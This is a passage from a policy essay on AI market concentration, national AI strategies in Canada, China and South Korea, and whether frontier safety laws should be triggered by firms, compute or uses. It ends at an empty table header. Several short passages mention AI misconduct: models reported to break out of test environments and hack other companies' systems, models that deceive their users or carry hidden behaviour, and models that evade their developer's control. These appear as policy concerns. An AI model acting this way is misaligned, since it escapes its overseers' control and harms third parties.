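Some people think fewer competitors would make AI development safer, because a developer that spends an extra two months on testing may lose customers to a rival that doesn't. Google's hurried response to ChatGPT, after years of caution, offers some support for this. A smaller group of developers would also find it easier to agree on precautions and check that everyone kept to them.

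But that pressure came largely from one competitor. How much a developer loses by delaying depends more on how close its nearest rival is than on how many rivals it has. Two developers a week apart could race harder than five developers six months apart, so mergers that cut the leading group from five to two might not slow anyone down.

The opposing view is that several independent laboratories are safer than one. Researchers and customers who think a laboratory is reckless can leave for another. If one firm trains all the best models, a flaw in its methods could affect everyone who uses them. Korinek and Vipra add that as AI becomes more powerful, market concentration could turn into an unprecedented accumulation of power. A monopolist could choose to go slowly, but outsiders would have little way to make it do so.

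AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption from antitrust law so that they can slow development together, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The administration calls the request "moat-digging" because a shared slowdown could protect the leaders from competition. FTC Chair Ferguson also doubted the sincerity of companies that want both more safety rules and an antitrust exemption, as Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports. Safety rules can also keep newcomers out if they are expensive to follow.

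Companies that agree to release better models less often may be sincere about safety and still benefit from the agreement. Such a deal resembles an agreement to restrict supply, which antitrust law exists to prevent. A narrow antitrust exemption could let developers share safety tests and warnings about dangerous behaviour without letting them discuss prices, customers or release dates.

A voluntary slowdown would also be hard to sustain. The best open-weight model is about three months behind the best public closed one, so three American firms that paused for six months could lose much of their public lead, unless the developers behind them depend heavily on copying them. A legal limit could cover every developer within the country's jurisdiction, and firms would not need an antitrust exemption to obey it.

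## Can a country build the ability to absorb AI research?

A country can build the ability to use AI research, mainly by training people and giving them models to work on. Few governments could afford to create a frontier developer. Canada paid for some of the research behind deep learning, but foreign companies captured much of its commercial value. South Korea is paying selected firms to build national models, and within sixteen months it decided it also needed a second, much larger programme.

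### From firms to countries

Cohen and Levinthal wrote about firms, and some of what they described has no equivalent in a country. A firm's managers can move a researcher to the product team, but nobody can order a university, a start-up and a ministry to work together. A firm usually owns what its staff invent, whereas a country can lose researchers to emigration and start-ups to foreign buyers. A country may therefore have excellent scientists and benefit little from their work.

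*Who Can Change Course?* (Tran, 2026) reviews 72 works on AI sovereignty, roughly a country's control over the AI it depends on. Tran adds that people in a country disagree about what a technology is for, and that a delay that would be wasteful in a firm may protect someone's rights.

Tran proposes the term "collective learning capacity" for what a country needs. Its institutions must recognise and retain knowledge, pass it to each other, protect people who challenge a decision, give somebody the authority to correct it, and keep a workable alternative. The first two conditions are close to absorptive capacity. The others concern whether anyone can act on what the country has learned. A hospital may discover that its AI system works badly but have to keep using it because it has no safe alternative.

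Tran also offers a simple equation, which in simplified notation is:

yearly change in capability = c·I − D

Here I is the flow of new opportunities to learn, c is the fraction that the country turns into lasting capability, and D is what it loses as people leave and knowledge goes out of date. Suppose I is 100, c is 0.2 and D is 15, so capability grows by 5 a year. If the government doubles I by buying computers but has no more people to use them, c may halve, and growth would stay at 5. Reducing D from 15 to 10 would double growth to 10 a year. Tran doesn't estimate these quantities for any country, and points out that we can't work them out from national statistics on research spending or computers.

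### Does domestic research speed up catching up?

The best-known cross-country evidence comes from Griffith, Redding and Van Reenen (2004), in *Mapping the two faces of R&D*. They followed manufacturing industries in twelve OECD countries and compared each industry's productivity with that of the same industry in the leading country. The core of their approach is:

productivity growth = a·R + b·R·G + other factors

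R is research spending as a share of output, and G measures how far the industry is behind the leader. The first term is the usual benefit of research, which is new inventions. The second term is absorptive capacity. If b is positive, research helps an industry more when it has more to learn from abroad.

With invented values of 0.4 for a and 0.8 for b, research spending equal to 3% of output would add about 1.4 percentage points to yearly growth in an industry just behind the leader (G = 0.1) and 2.4 points in one much further back (G = 0.5). Griffith and colleagues found that research contributed to both invention and catching up, and that the effects were economically important. Education also played a major role, while trade had only a small effect, which suggests that importing the leader's products helped less than having people who understood them.

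However, Lehto, Böckerman and Huovari (2011) studied individual plants and found that a plant's own research raised its productivity less the further it was behind the best in its industry. This would make b negative in the equation above. The results may differ because the twelve countries were all fairly rich, so even their weaker industries had the engineers to use foreign ideas, while a plant far behind its neighbours may lack them. If so, research helps most at a moderate distance from the frontier, and a country starting from almost nothing should begin with education.

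Both studies also measure productivity, which a country can raise by using technology that others already have, so their results can't show whether a country could build a frontier model.

### Canada

Canada recruited Geoffrey Hinton from the United States in 1987. In 2004, when neural networks were unfashionable, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research began funding a programme on them under him. In 2017 the government launched a national AI strategy with C$125 million, much of it for research institutes in Edmonton, Montreal and Toronto.

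When Google bought Hinton's company, none of the four bidders was Canadian. Canada had people who understood deep learning as well as anyone in the world, but it lacked a company with a search engine or similar business that could use the method immediately. The country kept its universities, and foreign firms later opened laboratories there, but most of the products and profits were elsewhere.

Canada's new approach is to own part of an AI developer, though not a frontier one. In October 2026 the government committed up to C$1.6 billion to an equity stake in Cohere, alongside private investors including Nvidia, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (2026). Cohere, founded in Toronto in 2019, builds models mainly for businesses and governments, as AFP's *Canada buying stake in AI firm Cohere to bolster tech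 sovereignty* (2026) explains.

*Why Canada invested in Cohere* (Soltys, 2026) reports that Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, presents such stakes as a way to stop AI champions leaving the country. Cohere promised to stay Canadian (Potter, 2026, *Ottawa's $1.6 billion stake in Cohere comes with a promise*). That promise may keep its headquarters in Canada, but its researchers can still leave, and Canada's earlier loss began when three researchers joined Google.

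### China

China is the strongest example of a country catching up. Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba are all building models fairly close to the frontier. In 2017 the Chinese government set the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, yet the best Chinese open-weight model is only about three months behind the best public closed model.

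Chinese firms were trying to acquire this expertise before most governments had an AI policy. Baidu bid for Hinton's company in 2012. Tran cites World Bank figures showing that China's research spending and number of researchers grew rapidly over the past decade. Distilling American models probably helped Chinese firms too.

The Chinese state has also paid for part of this. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, says that leading Chinese developers are making heavy losses and that state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing keep them going. The cost of this support is unclear, and Tran notes that published figures for private investment in AI are not directly comparable with Chinese state finance.

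State money alone doesn't seem to be enough. Barabuffi, Cricchio and colleagues (2026), in *The network advantage*, studied 26 Chinese regions from 2006 to 2020 to see whether writing AI papers with researchers in other regions led to more AI patents at home. Strong regions tend to choose each other as partners, which would exaggerate the apparent benefit. To allow for this, the study used the locations of leading universities founded before 1966, which could not have been chosen with modern AI in mind.

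Joint research increased patenting, but almost entirely in regions where private Chinese firms did most of the high-technology research. Regions dominated by state-owned or foreign-owned firms saw essentially no increase. Patents are a poor guide to who can train a good model, and the data end before the present AI boom. Still, the finding suggests that connecting researchers helps a region only if local firms have the ability and the incentive to use what they learn. The same may be true of Canada, where foreign firms controlled much of the commercial AI research.

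### South Korea

South Korea launched a contest in June 2025 to build a national model with at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading ones. The government chose five teams, gave them chips and eliminated the weakest in stages. The second evaluation, in August 2026, left three teams (Lee, 2026, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*). Judges gave up to 40 points for test scores, 35 for expert assessments and 25 for user evaluations.

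The start-up Motif was eliminated, although its model ranked tenth in the world on Artificial Analysis's index and first among models from outside the United States and China. Officials thought the model was less usable than the others. Usability is a reasonable criterion for a product but an odd one for a programme meant to match the leaders, and the decision shows how hard it is for a government to pick the most skilled firm. Motif had also joined only in early 2026, to replace an eliminated team, so the government might easily have missed it.

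*Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026) reports that by September the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, had called the evaluation system out of step with global standards. A lawmaker, Han Dong-hoon, replied that American and Chinese models had already been improving when the contest began, and that a strategy had been missing.

In October the government announced a separate frontier project, due to begin in March 2027, with 4.7 trillion won of public equity that firms must match with private money. *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026) reports that the project aims to compete with the leading Chinese open models, which are behind the frontier. The older contest continues, with more emphasis on models for particular industries.

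The table compares these commitments with the nearly $10 billion Anthropic spent on computing in the third quarter of 2026. *'We will invest 21.3 trillion won'* (Stan, 2026) gives the total for 2027, and *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억* (안, 2026) gives the contest figure.

| Public commitment | Approximate value in US dollars | How long it would pay for Anthropic's computing |
|---|---|---|
| Chips for one South Korean contest team, six months | $30 million | 7 hours |
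| Canada's stake in Cohere | $1.2 billion | 11 days |
| South Korea's frontier project | $3.5 billion | 1 month |
| All South Korea's proposed AI spending in 2027 | $16 billion | 5 months |

Anthropic's figure includes serving customers, so the comparison exaggerates the gap in research compute. But the frontier project would buy only 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips. Even if each did the work of ten H100s, they would provide about an eighth of the compute Anthropic probably used for research at the end of 2025. Since compute accounts for most of the improvement in frontier models, South Korea is unlikely to reach the frontier this way unless its researchers are far more efficient than their competitors.

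The contest may have been worthwhile anyway. An industry official told Nam that it had expanded the country's pool of talent. South Korea also changed course within sixteen months, which looks like the institutional learning Tran has in mind. But Tran would first want to see the evidence behind the decision, since governments also change plans for political reasons.

### What is left when the money stops?

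A rough way to judge an AI policy is by what the country would still have five years after the funding ended. Paying to train researchers does best on that test. Arora and colleagues found that companies responded to the supply of relevant PhDs but barely to the supply of papers, so a grant that supports doctoral students is probably more useful to industry than one that just produces publications. The graduates may well go abroad, as Canada's did. A government can reduce that risk by funding work they can't easily do elsewhere, or by making sure local firms have a reason to hire them.

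Immigration can bring in experience much faster. Hinton's move to Toronto was probably one of the most cost-effective gains any country has made in AI, though nobody considered it AI policy at the time. One experienced person can train dozens of others, and Cohen and Levinthal's theory implies that this matters most where few people know the field. But a country that attracts researchers with visas and salaries can lose them to one that offers more chips.

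Public spending on computing mostly buys equipment that will be obsolete, or nearly so, after five years. *Canada cannot rent its AI future forever* (Sandle, 2026) reports that Canada's computing strategy commits billions to supercomputers and data centres. This money can build skill if local engineers run the machines and local researchers use them to train models. LG's AI laboratory, for example, said it had to build a larger model to compete and would apply the know-how it gained to the next stage (안 and 서, 2026, *'국가대표 AI' 2차 관문 넘은 LG·SKT·업스테이지*). LG was defending a result that had improved only modestly, so it had a motive to stress what it had learned, but the claim is plausible.

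South Korea's frontier budget depends heavily on this kind of learning. Of the 4.7 trillion won, 3.9 trillion is for chips and 0.8 trillion is for training data. Researchers' salaries would presumably have to come from the private half of the funding. If the firms can't recruit enough experienced people, the country will mainly have bought Nvidia hardware.

Government purchasing gives a developer customers and real problems to solve. Canada's developers lacked ready uses for their research, a weakness that purchasing addresses and research grants don't. Purchasing also builds skill in government if officials test competing systems themselves instead of relying on suppliers' claims. But a ministry may buy a poor domestic model out of loyalty, and its staff would then benefit less from AI than they would have with a foreign model.

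Support for a national champion is the hardest option to judge. It keeps a team together and lets it practise on large models, and a public stake could earn a return. But the government has to choose a firm before it knows which one is best. South Korea's contest spread that risk over several teams, each of which learned something about training a model. The country's planned frontier project would concentrate chips and people, perhaps in a single new company. That makes sense if the aim is to approach the frontier, which none of the smaller teams could afford to do, but several modest teams are probably better for building a broad base of skill.

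Who owns a laboratory also matters less for a country's skills than for its profits. Google bought the British company DeepMind in 2014, but the laboratory stayed in London and went on training researchers there.

South Korea hasn't fully settled which aim it is pursuing. In *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026), Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University said the government needed to define its goal because next year's frontier will differ from today's. Another professor, Lee Seong-yeob, expected companies to abandon the national models as soon as a better domestic frontier model existed.

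### Ding's case for adoption

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks governments pay too much attention to who invents a technology first. In his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, he argues that general-purpose technologies such as electricity and computers change the balance of power mainly as they gradually spread throughout the economy. The country that adopts them widely gains most, and it may not be the one that leads in invention.

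Ding's best example is the late nineteenth century, when Germany led in chemistry and had many of the best scientists. The United States was weaker in research, but it had a large supply of mechanical engineers, who helped spread machine tools and methods for making interchangeable parts through many industries. It became the leading economic power. Ding describes a similar pattern in the 1980s, when Japan overtook American firms in consumer electronics and memory chips but did not overtake the American economy. American businesses adopted computers more widely, and American universities trained more people to work with them.

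This still supports building absorptive capacity, but in different places. Ding would spend less on a few elite laboratories and more on ordinary engineers who can fit a technology to a factory, bank or hospital. This approach also suits smaller countries, because a thousand firms can learn to use a model for much less than it costs to build one. Tran cites Eurostat figures showing that 20% of EU firms with at least ten people used AI in 2025, even counting occasional users, which left plenty of room for wider adoption.

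Ding relies on a few historical cases, and each has other possible explanations, such as America's size and resources. AI could also differ from earlier technologies. If AI does more and more of the research, a country that leads in AI might pull ahead in many other fields before its rivals could adopt what it had already released. Bae gave roughly this reason for pursuing frontier AI, warning that the gap between countries with it and those without could become much wider.

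The argument also depends on continued access. A nineteenth-century manufacturer that bought a machine tool could keep using it even if relations with the seller broke down, but a company that rents a closed AI model loses it if the developer or the developer's government withdraws access. Ding is probably right that adoption offers most countries more value for money, but they would still need enough expertise to choose, adapt and replace a model.

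### Chinese models in American companies

Adopting AI can create dependence on foreign models, even in the country with the leading laboratories. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairmen of the two House committees published the results of a seven-month investigation into American firms' use of Chinese open-weight models. Their case studies were Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. The firms chose the models because they were cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best American ones. Airbnb runs its own versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, where an assistant handles about 80,000 interactions with guests and hosts a day, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026).

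The chairmen compare this with Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. In 2012 another House committee warned that Huawei's equipment threatened American networks, but small carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later paid $5 billion to remove and replace it. The chairmen think AI models could be harder to remove, because developers can adapt and rename a model and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from. The chairmen want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models.

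The comparison with Huawei is only partly convincing. Nobody in Beijing can switch off a model that Airbnb has already downloaded, and neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer. In that respect, the firms are less exposed than if they rented a closed model. On Ding's view, they may even be getting a bargain, since Chinese investors and taxpayers cover the developers' losses while American companies benefit.

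Users of these models depend on access to the next one. The chairmen report that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. If the next model came with such terms or restrictions, a firm that had built its products around one family of models would have to pay more, fall behind or switch. Even guaranteed access would leave a separate security concern, because a model might contain flaws or hidden behaviour that ordinary tests miss.

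How serious this is depends on how much work it takes to switch models, which the chairmen put at months in some cases. Whether a firm has kept a workable alternative, Tran's idea, is a better test than a model's country of origin. A migration the firm has tried is much stronger evidence of an alternative than a list of other suppliers. Airbnb, for instance, could run a sample of its customer messages through an American model every few months and keep a few engineers who know how to adapt it. That would cost something every year, but far less than training its own model.

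## Should safety rules cover firms, models or uses?

Safety rules for frontier AI should apply mainly to firms, because much of what could go wrong depends on how a developer tests, guards and uses its models. Deciding which firms to cover is harder. A law's regulatory trigger is the condition that brings a firm, model or use under it, and most triggers lawmakers have tried measure something other than danger.

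Lawmakers can decide what triggers a law separately from what duties it imposes. For example, a law could apply to any firm that has trained a very large model and require that firm to check the backgrounds of its staff, a duty that has little to do with the model's size. The case for focusing on firms is stronger for the duties than for the trigger.

### The case for regulating firms

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues for rules triggered by characteristics of the firm, such as its research spending. The argument starts from the small number of firms building frontier systems, which Ball and Ramakrishnan put at five to ten in America. Building such a system cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. A regulator with a small expert staff can get to know ten firms. Start-ups stay outside the rules, so they don't bear costs that only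 a large company can easily afford. The number of firms at the frontier has stayed small since the paper was published.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also think firms change more slowly than models. In September 2024, the month California's governor vetoed a safety bill based on training compute, OpenAI released o1, a model whose improvement came mainly from working through a problem before answering. Lawmakers who had expected the next advance to come from a much larger training run had prepared for the wrong kind of advance. But they could easily have named the company responsible, and legislators need no technical training to follow which companies lead.

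Many of the risks also come from a firm's conduct. Suppose a developer discovers a method that makes powerful models much cheaper to train, and a foreign government steals it. A rule about models wouldn't cover the theft, because no model caused it. Nor would it cover a firm that fails to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems, or one that quietly abolishes an internal check on such risks. Two models can also be more dangerous together than apart, so the danger depends on what the firm lets them do together. For example, one model might act skilfully on its own but lack information about biological weapons that a weaker model can supply.

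Recent events support this premise. In her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Representative Sara Jacobs complained of models that "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems." Those models caused trouble while their developers were still testing them, so rules that began at release would have come too late.

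Ball and Ramakrishnan compare frontier AI to banking, where American law often sets requirements by the size of the firm. A failure inside a bank can make a safe account risky overnight, whereas a drug doesn't usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory. A chatbot that runs in its developer's data centre is like the bank account, because people keep finding new ways to attack it and the developer has to keep monitoring it. An open-weight model is more like the drug. Once people have downloaded it, the developer can't fix or withdraw their copies, so careful testing before release matters more than supervision afterwards. Firm-based rules would still need some duties tied to particular models.

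A practical advantage of firm-based rules is that they don't have to define what counts as a new model. Developers constantly adjust, combine and add software to the models they have. If the law requires a safety report for every new model, firms must report every minor change under a strict definition and can leave out important changes under a loose one. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead have covered firms report at regular intervals on any major new capability or dangerous tendency in anything they are training, storing or running. The firms would also report any decision likely to increase capability or risk substantially, whether or not they called the result a new model.

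### Training compute and capability

Most lawmakers have used training compute as the trigger, with good reason. Bullock and colleagues (2024), in *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, point out that others can verify it. A developer can also estimate it before training starts, so it knows early whether the law will apply. Toner and Fist, who summarised a series of expert workshops in 2023, expected new capabilities to appear first in models trained with enormous amounts of compute. They added that the cost of such models would automatically exempt small developers. Mertens and colleagues found that compute accounted for most of the improvement in the best models up to early 2025, which supports the expectation about new capabilities.

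Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that training compute is becoming a worse guide to danger. OpenAI's o1-mini beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, although its training almost certainly used less than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's vetoed bill, SB 1047. Models like this also do better with more computing time to answer, which is not counted in training compute.

Training compute is also getting harder to define. Developers train models on text that other models wrote, and lawmakers would have to decide whether the compute used to produce that text counts. They would also have to decide how to treat failed runs and models that keep learning after release. If a covered model designs a better and cheaper successor, someone has to decide whether the successor is covered too. Two states could answer these questions differently, so a model might be covered in one and not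 in the other.

A fixed compute threshold also becomes too strict and too lenient over time. Training with 10²⁶ operations takes about 70 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips running at 40% of their peak speed. At an assumed $2 an hour, that costs $140 million. If the price of computing halves every two years, the same run will cost $17.5 million after six years, and many ordinary companies will cross the threshold. *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (Maldonado) cites Epoch AI's projection that about 30 notable models will exceed 10²⁶ operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

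Algorithmic progress lets capable models stay below a training-compute threshold. At the rate of shared progress that Mertens and colleagues estimated, a model trained in early 2025 with about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations could match one trained with 10²⁶ a little over two years earlier.

The drafters of SB 1047 tried to fix both problems, but in different versions of the bill. According to Bullock and colleagues, the May 2024 version also covered any model likely to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with 10²⁶ operations, which would have included models that reached that performance with less compute. The final version dropped this provision and required a training cost above $100 million, which would have exempted cheaper models.

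Caputo (2025) worried in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that if developers stopped relying on ever larger training runs, many more companies would produce frontier models and regulators would lose track of them. So far, that has not happened. Reasoning models spread quickly, but the leading group is still small and its spending on chips has grown. Compute is therefore still a decent way to identify the leading firms, though it works poorly for comparing two models.

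Lawmakers could instead use capability as the trigger. Maldonado wants Congress to have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, define frontier models by their dangerous capabilities and update the definition regularly. This test comes closest to measuring danger. Unlike a spending test, it would also reward a developer for making a model less dangerous.

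Ball and Ramakrishnan object that a law triggered by dangerous capabilities would give developers a reason not to look for them. Experts also disagree about how to measure these capabilities, and one purpose of the law is to learn more about them. An outside tester would weaken the incentive, but it would need access to the model before anyone knew whether the law applied. Capability tests therefore seem more useful as a second stage, after a cruder trigger has identified which developers to examine.

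The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, but a developer can try to show that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as posing systemic risk, taking into account factors such as test results and the number of users. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) similarly recommends that governments be able to change the threshold and to replace training compute as the measure.

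### Rules about uses

Harm to people often comes from a particular use of AI, whatever model is behind it. If a bank's system wrongly refuses someone a loan, the harm is the same whether the model is large or small. The bank also knows what the system is for, which the developer of a general-purpose model may not. Governments already have regulators for lending, medicine and insurance. Supporters of use-based rules add that such rules leave developers free to experiment.

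Rules that cover uses work badly for some of the risks that most worry people about frontier models. If training has made a model deceptive, its users probably can't tell or fix it, and they may be the ones it deceives. Lawmakers would also have to list the dangerous uses of a general-purpose technology before people had invented them.

Use-based rules can also reach many people. Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss HB 1709, a bill that Texas legislators seriously considered until March 2025. It would have required developers, distributors and all but small businesses using AI to write risk plans and impact assessments for any system that could materially affect a person's access to a job or to services such as banking and insurance. Because the bill defined a decision so broadly, a company that advertised a job on social media might have had to assess the algorithm that chose who saw the advertisement,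 and it might have needed another assessment if it had used a chatbot to draft the job description. Ball and Ramakrishnan are right to cite Jeffrey Ding's work on how technologies spread, because a rule like this would fall hardest on ordinary firms trying to adopt AI.

But HB 1709 is better evidence of bad drafting than of a flaw in all use-based rules. A law that covered only the final decision on a loan would avoid most of these problems. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that some uses may need rules. Maldonado would address discrimination and privacy in separate laws about how people use AI, and limit frontier laws to catastrophic risks. This seems sensible because the problems need different remedies, such as lending rules to prevent discrimination and better security at frontier laboratories to prevent model theft.

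### Which firms?

Ball and Ramakrishnan give an example of a rule that would cover a firm if it spent more than $1 billion on certain AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. Only spending on developing general-purpose models meant to reason about as well as a typical person, or better, would count. They would also consider a test based only on compute spending, or one that combined the two.

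A spending test avoids some of the problems of measuring compute. For example, a failed training run costs money just as a successful one does, so nobody has to decide whether to count it. But a spending test has its own accounting problems. A firm that rents its computing and one that designs its own chips could report different costs for the same experiment. Google would also have to say how much of its engineers' time went to covered research and how much to improving search.

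The dollar threshold may need updating more often than Ball and Ramakrishnan expect. The list of leading firms has been fairly stable, as the argument requires, but their spending has changed quickly. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023, so a $1 billion threshold would not have covered it that year unless it also spent, or planned to spend, another $567 million on staff and other research costs. By the third quarter of 2026, it was probably spending $1 billion on research compute about every two weeks.

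One solution would be a relative threshold, such as covering any firm that spent at least a tenth as much as the largest spender. If the largest spent $40 billion, the threshold would be $4 billion. It would adjust automatically as spending changed, but the regulator would need to publish it each year so that firms knew whether they were covered.

The trigger measures spending, which can be a poor guide to absorptive capacity. A skilled team with $100 million might make better use of a newly published method than a poorly run one with $2 billion. If the concern is which firms can turn a breakthrough into a frontier system, a direct test of that ability would be natural.

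Absorptive capacity, a firm's ability to learn from and use others' research, would probably make a poor legal test. A law could count the employees who had helped train a frontier model, or measure how quickly a firm had reproduced others' results. But Meta would do well on most such measures and still trails the leaders. Job titles are also too vague for a reliable count of experienced staff, and that count can change within days if a firm hires a whole team, as Microsoft did with Inflection's. Firms might also avoid hiring or publishing to stay below the legal threshold. And a company needs to know in advance whether a law applies to it, whereas absorptive capacity is easiest to see after a firm has used it.

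Absorptive capacity could still be a reason for a regulator to look more closely. A law could let the regulator designate a firm below the spending threshold if it had hired, say, 30 people who had led parts of a frontier training run and had arranged enough computing power to make use of their skills. The law could also apply immediately to a firm that took over most of a covered developer's research team, without waiting for the next year's accounts.

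### Splitting the company

People change their behaviour to stay below thresholds. American financial institutions must report transactions above $10,000, and Toner and Fist note that many people and businesses split large transactions into smaller ones to avoid being reported. Similarly, a developer that spent $3.2 billion a year on research could divide the work among four subsidiaries that each spent $800 million, so that none reached a $1 billion threshold.

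Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that other areas of law have dealt with this trick. Courts can "pierce the corporate veil", holding a company's owners responsible when the company is little more than a front. In bankruptcy, they can pool the assets and debts of related companies. American labour law can treat several businesses as a single employer if they operate as one, and banking rules take into account which companies are under common control. A similar rule for AI would count the four subsidiaries' combined spending of $3.2 billion.

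California's SB 53 already does something like this by counting a developer's revenue together with that of its affiliates. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would have created a public register and required developers to disclose their ultimate owners, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. Ball and Ramakrishnan also expect cheating to be fairly obvious, because so few companies can credibly claim to be at the frontier. Four subsidiaries that shared researchers and data centres would be hard to hide.

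Partnerships between separate companies are harder to cover. Suppose a cloud company and an independent laboratory each spend $700 million on a joint model. Neither controls the other, so a test of common control wouldn't combine their spending. The UK competition authority's finding on Microsoft and OpenAI shows that this is realistic. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest covering related entities that act "in concert", and a law could count all the spending on a joint model against each partner. It would need an exception for investors who supplied money but took no part in the research.

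A firm could also relabel its research as product development or delay a large purchase from December to January. Auditors could catch some relabelling, and adding up spending over several years would make delays less useful.

A compute threshold is probably easier to evade than a rule that covers firms. A developer could distil a larger model into a smaller one, or improve a model after its main training run and argue that the extra computing didn't count. Creating unnecessary subsidiaries looks suspicious, but distilling or improving a model is often good engineering, so a regulator would struggle to prove that the developer did it to avoid the law.

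### What the laws and bills do

American states have mostly combined a test of the model with a test of the firm. According to Maldonado, California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and applies its strictest rules to developers with revenue of at least $500 million. New York's RAISE Act originally included a minimum computing cost of $100 million and covered distilled models, but in March 2026 the state replaced these provisions with California's wording. Illinois has a similar law. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the state laws use revenue only to define a large developer. The Great American AI Act, a federal draft from earlier in 2026, would have excluded developers with revenue below $50 million.

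Two members of that draft's team, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, turned part of it into the FRONTIER Act. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House sent the bill to committee on 23 July. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* describes three tiers in that version. Developers entered the lowest tier by training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the higher tiers depended on revenue and on AI spending over 36 months. Only about five firms would have been in the top tier. Of these proposals, this version comes closest to Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger.

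Trahan released a revised version in November. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that this version added a category of catastrophic risk from AI that improves itself and set a federal minimum that states could exceed. The July version would have overridden new state laws on auditing, incident reporting and risk disclosure for frontier models, according to FAI's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*.

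Two other major federal proposals had appeared by early December. Senator Adam Schiff had announced the MONITOR Act (Targeted News Service, 3 December), and Representatives Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer had produced a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares all three proposals. None is law, and none would override stronger state laws.

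| Law or bill | Status in December 2026 | Trigger | Main duties | Firms caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Law | Model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; strictest duties if revenue is at least $500 million | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents | Probably all the leading American developers |
| New York's RAISE Act | Law, amended in March 2026 | Same as California's | Similar to California's | Probably the same firms |
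| EU AI Act, systemic-risk category | Law | General-purpose model with high-impact capabilities, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Evaluate and reduce risks, report serious incidents | The leading developers and some using a tenth as much compute |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in July, revised in November | July version: 10²⁶ operations, then revenue and AI spending | Report on risks and incidents, with outside verification | July version: about five in the top tier |
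| MONITOR Act | Introduced in December | Release of an advanced model | Get approval before release | Depends on what counts as advanced |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Internal or external deployment of a frontier model | Meet government standards and admit government evaluators | Depends on what counts as a frontier model |

The rules differ more in the duties they impose than in what triggers them. Before the autumn bills, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation complained in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that no existing law required a developer's safety practices to be good enough for the risks. A firm could comply with a disclosure law by publishing a weak plan and following it. The SAFE AI Act would change this by having the government set safety standards and letting the Commerce Secretary block a dangerous model.

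The SAFE AI Act also includes the duties that depend most on a firm's conduct. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them internally. CAISI could limit how fast a developer increased its capabilities or the resources it put into frontier models, and could require meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. A rule that applied only after a model's release couldn't do that, because a laboratory could automate its research with a model it never released. However, most of the bill's measures would take 18 months to start, which is a long time at the current pace of AI development.

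The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk shows why a law aimed at firms still needs detailed provisions about models. The July text, in Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), includes a model that evades its developer's control, or one that, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would count as murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. It excludes information already public in much the same form. According to Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), a firm that broke an emergency order about such a risk could have faced a penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day.

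Revenue is a questionable way to choose which firms to cover. It shows who can afford to comply and roughly how widely a developer's products are used, but a laboratory can be dangerous before it sells anything. A modern equivalent of early DeepMind, with $5 billion from investors and no customers, would escape the strictest duties under SB 53, while a $1 billion spending test would cover it as soon as it planned to spend that much in a year. Lowering the compute threshold doesn't solve this if the revenue test stays. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) describes a federal draft with a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's, alongside a revenue test of $500 million.

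### Four invented developers

Four hypothetical firms can illustrate the choice. The first is a giant laboratory. The second cheaply distils the laboratory's models, and its own model is a few months behind at finding software flaws. The third is a bank that adapts a downloaded model to help decide on loans. The fourth is a small firm with a new training method, and its model finds software flaws as well as the laboratory's does.

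| Developer | Yearly AI research spending | Yearly revenue | Operations used in its own training |
|---|---|---|---|
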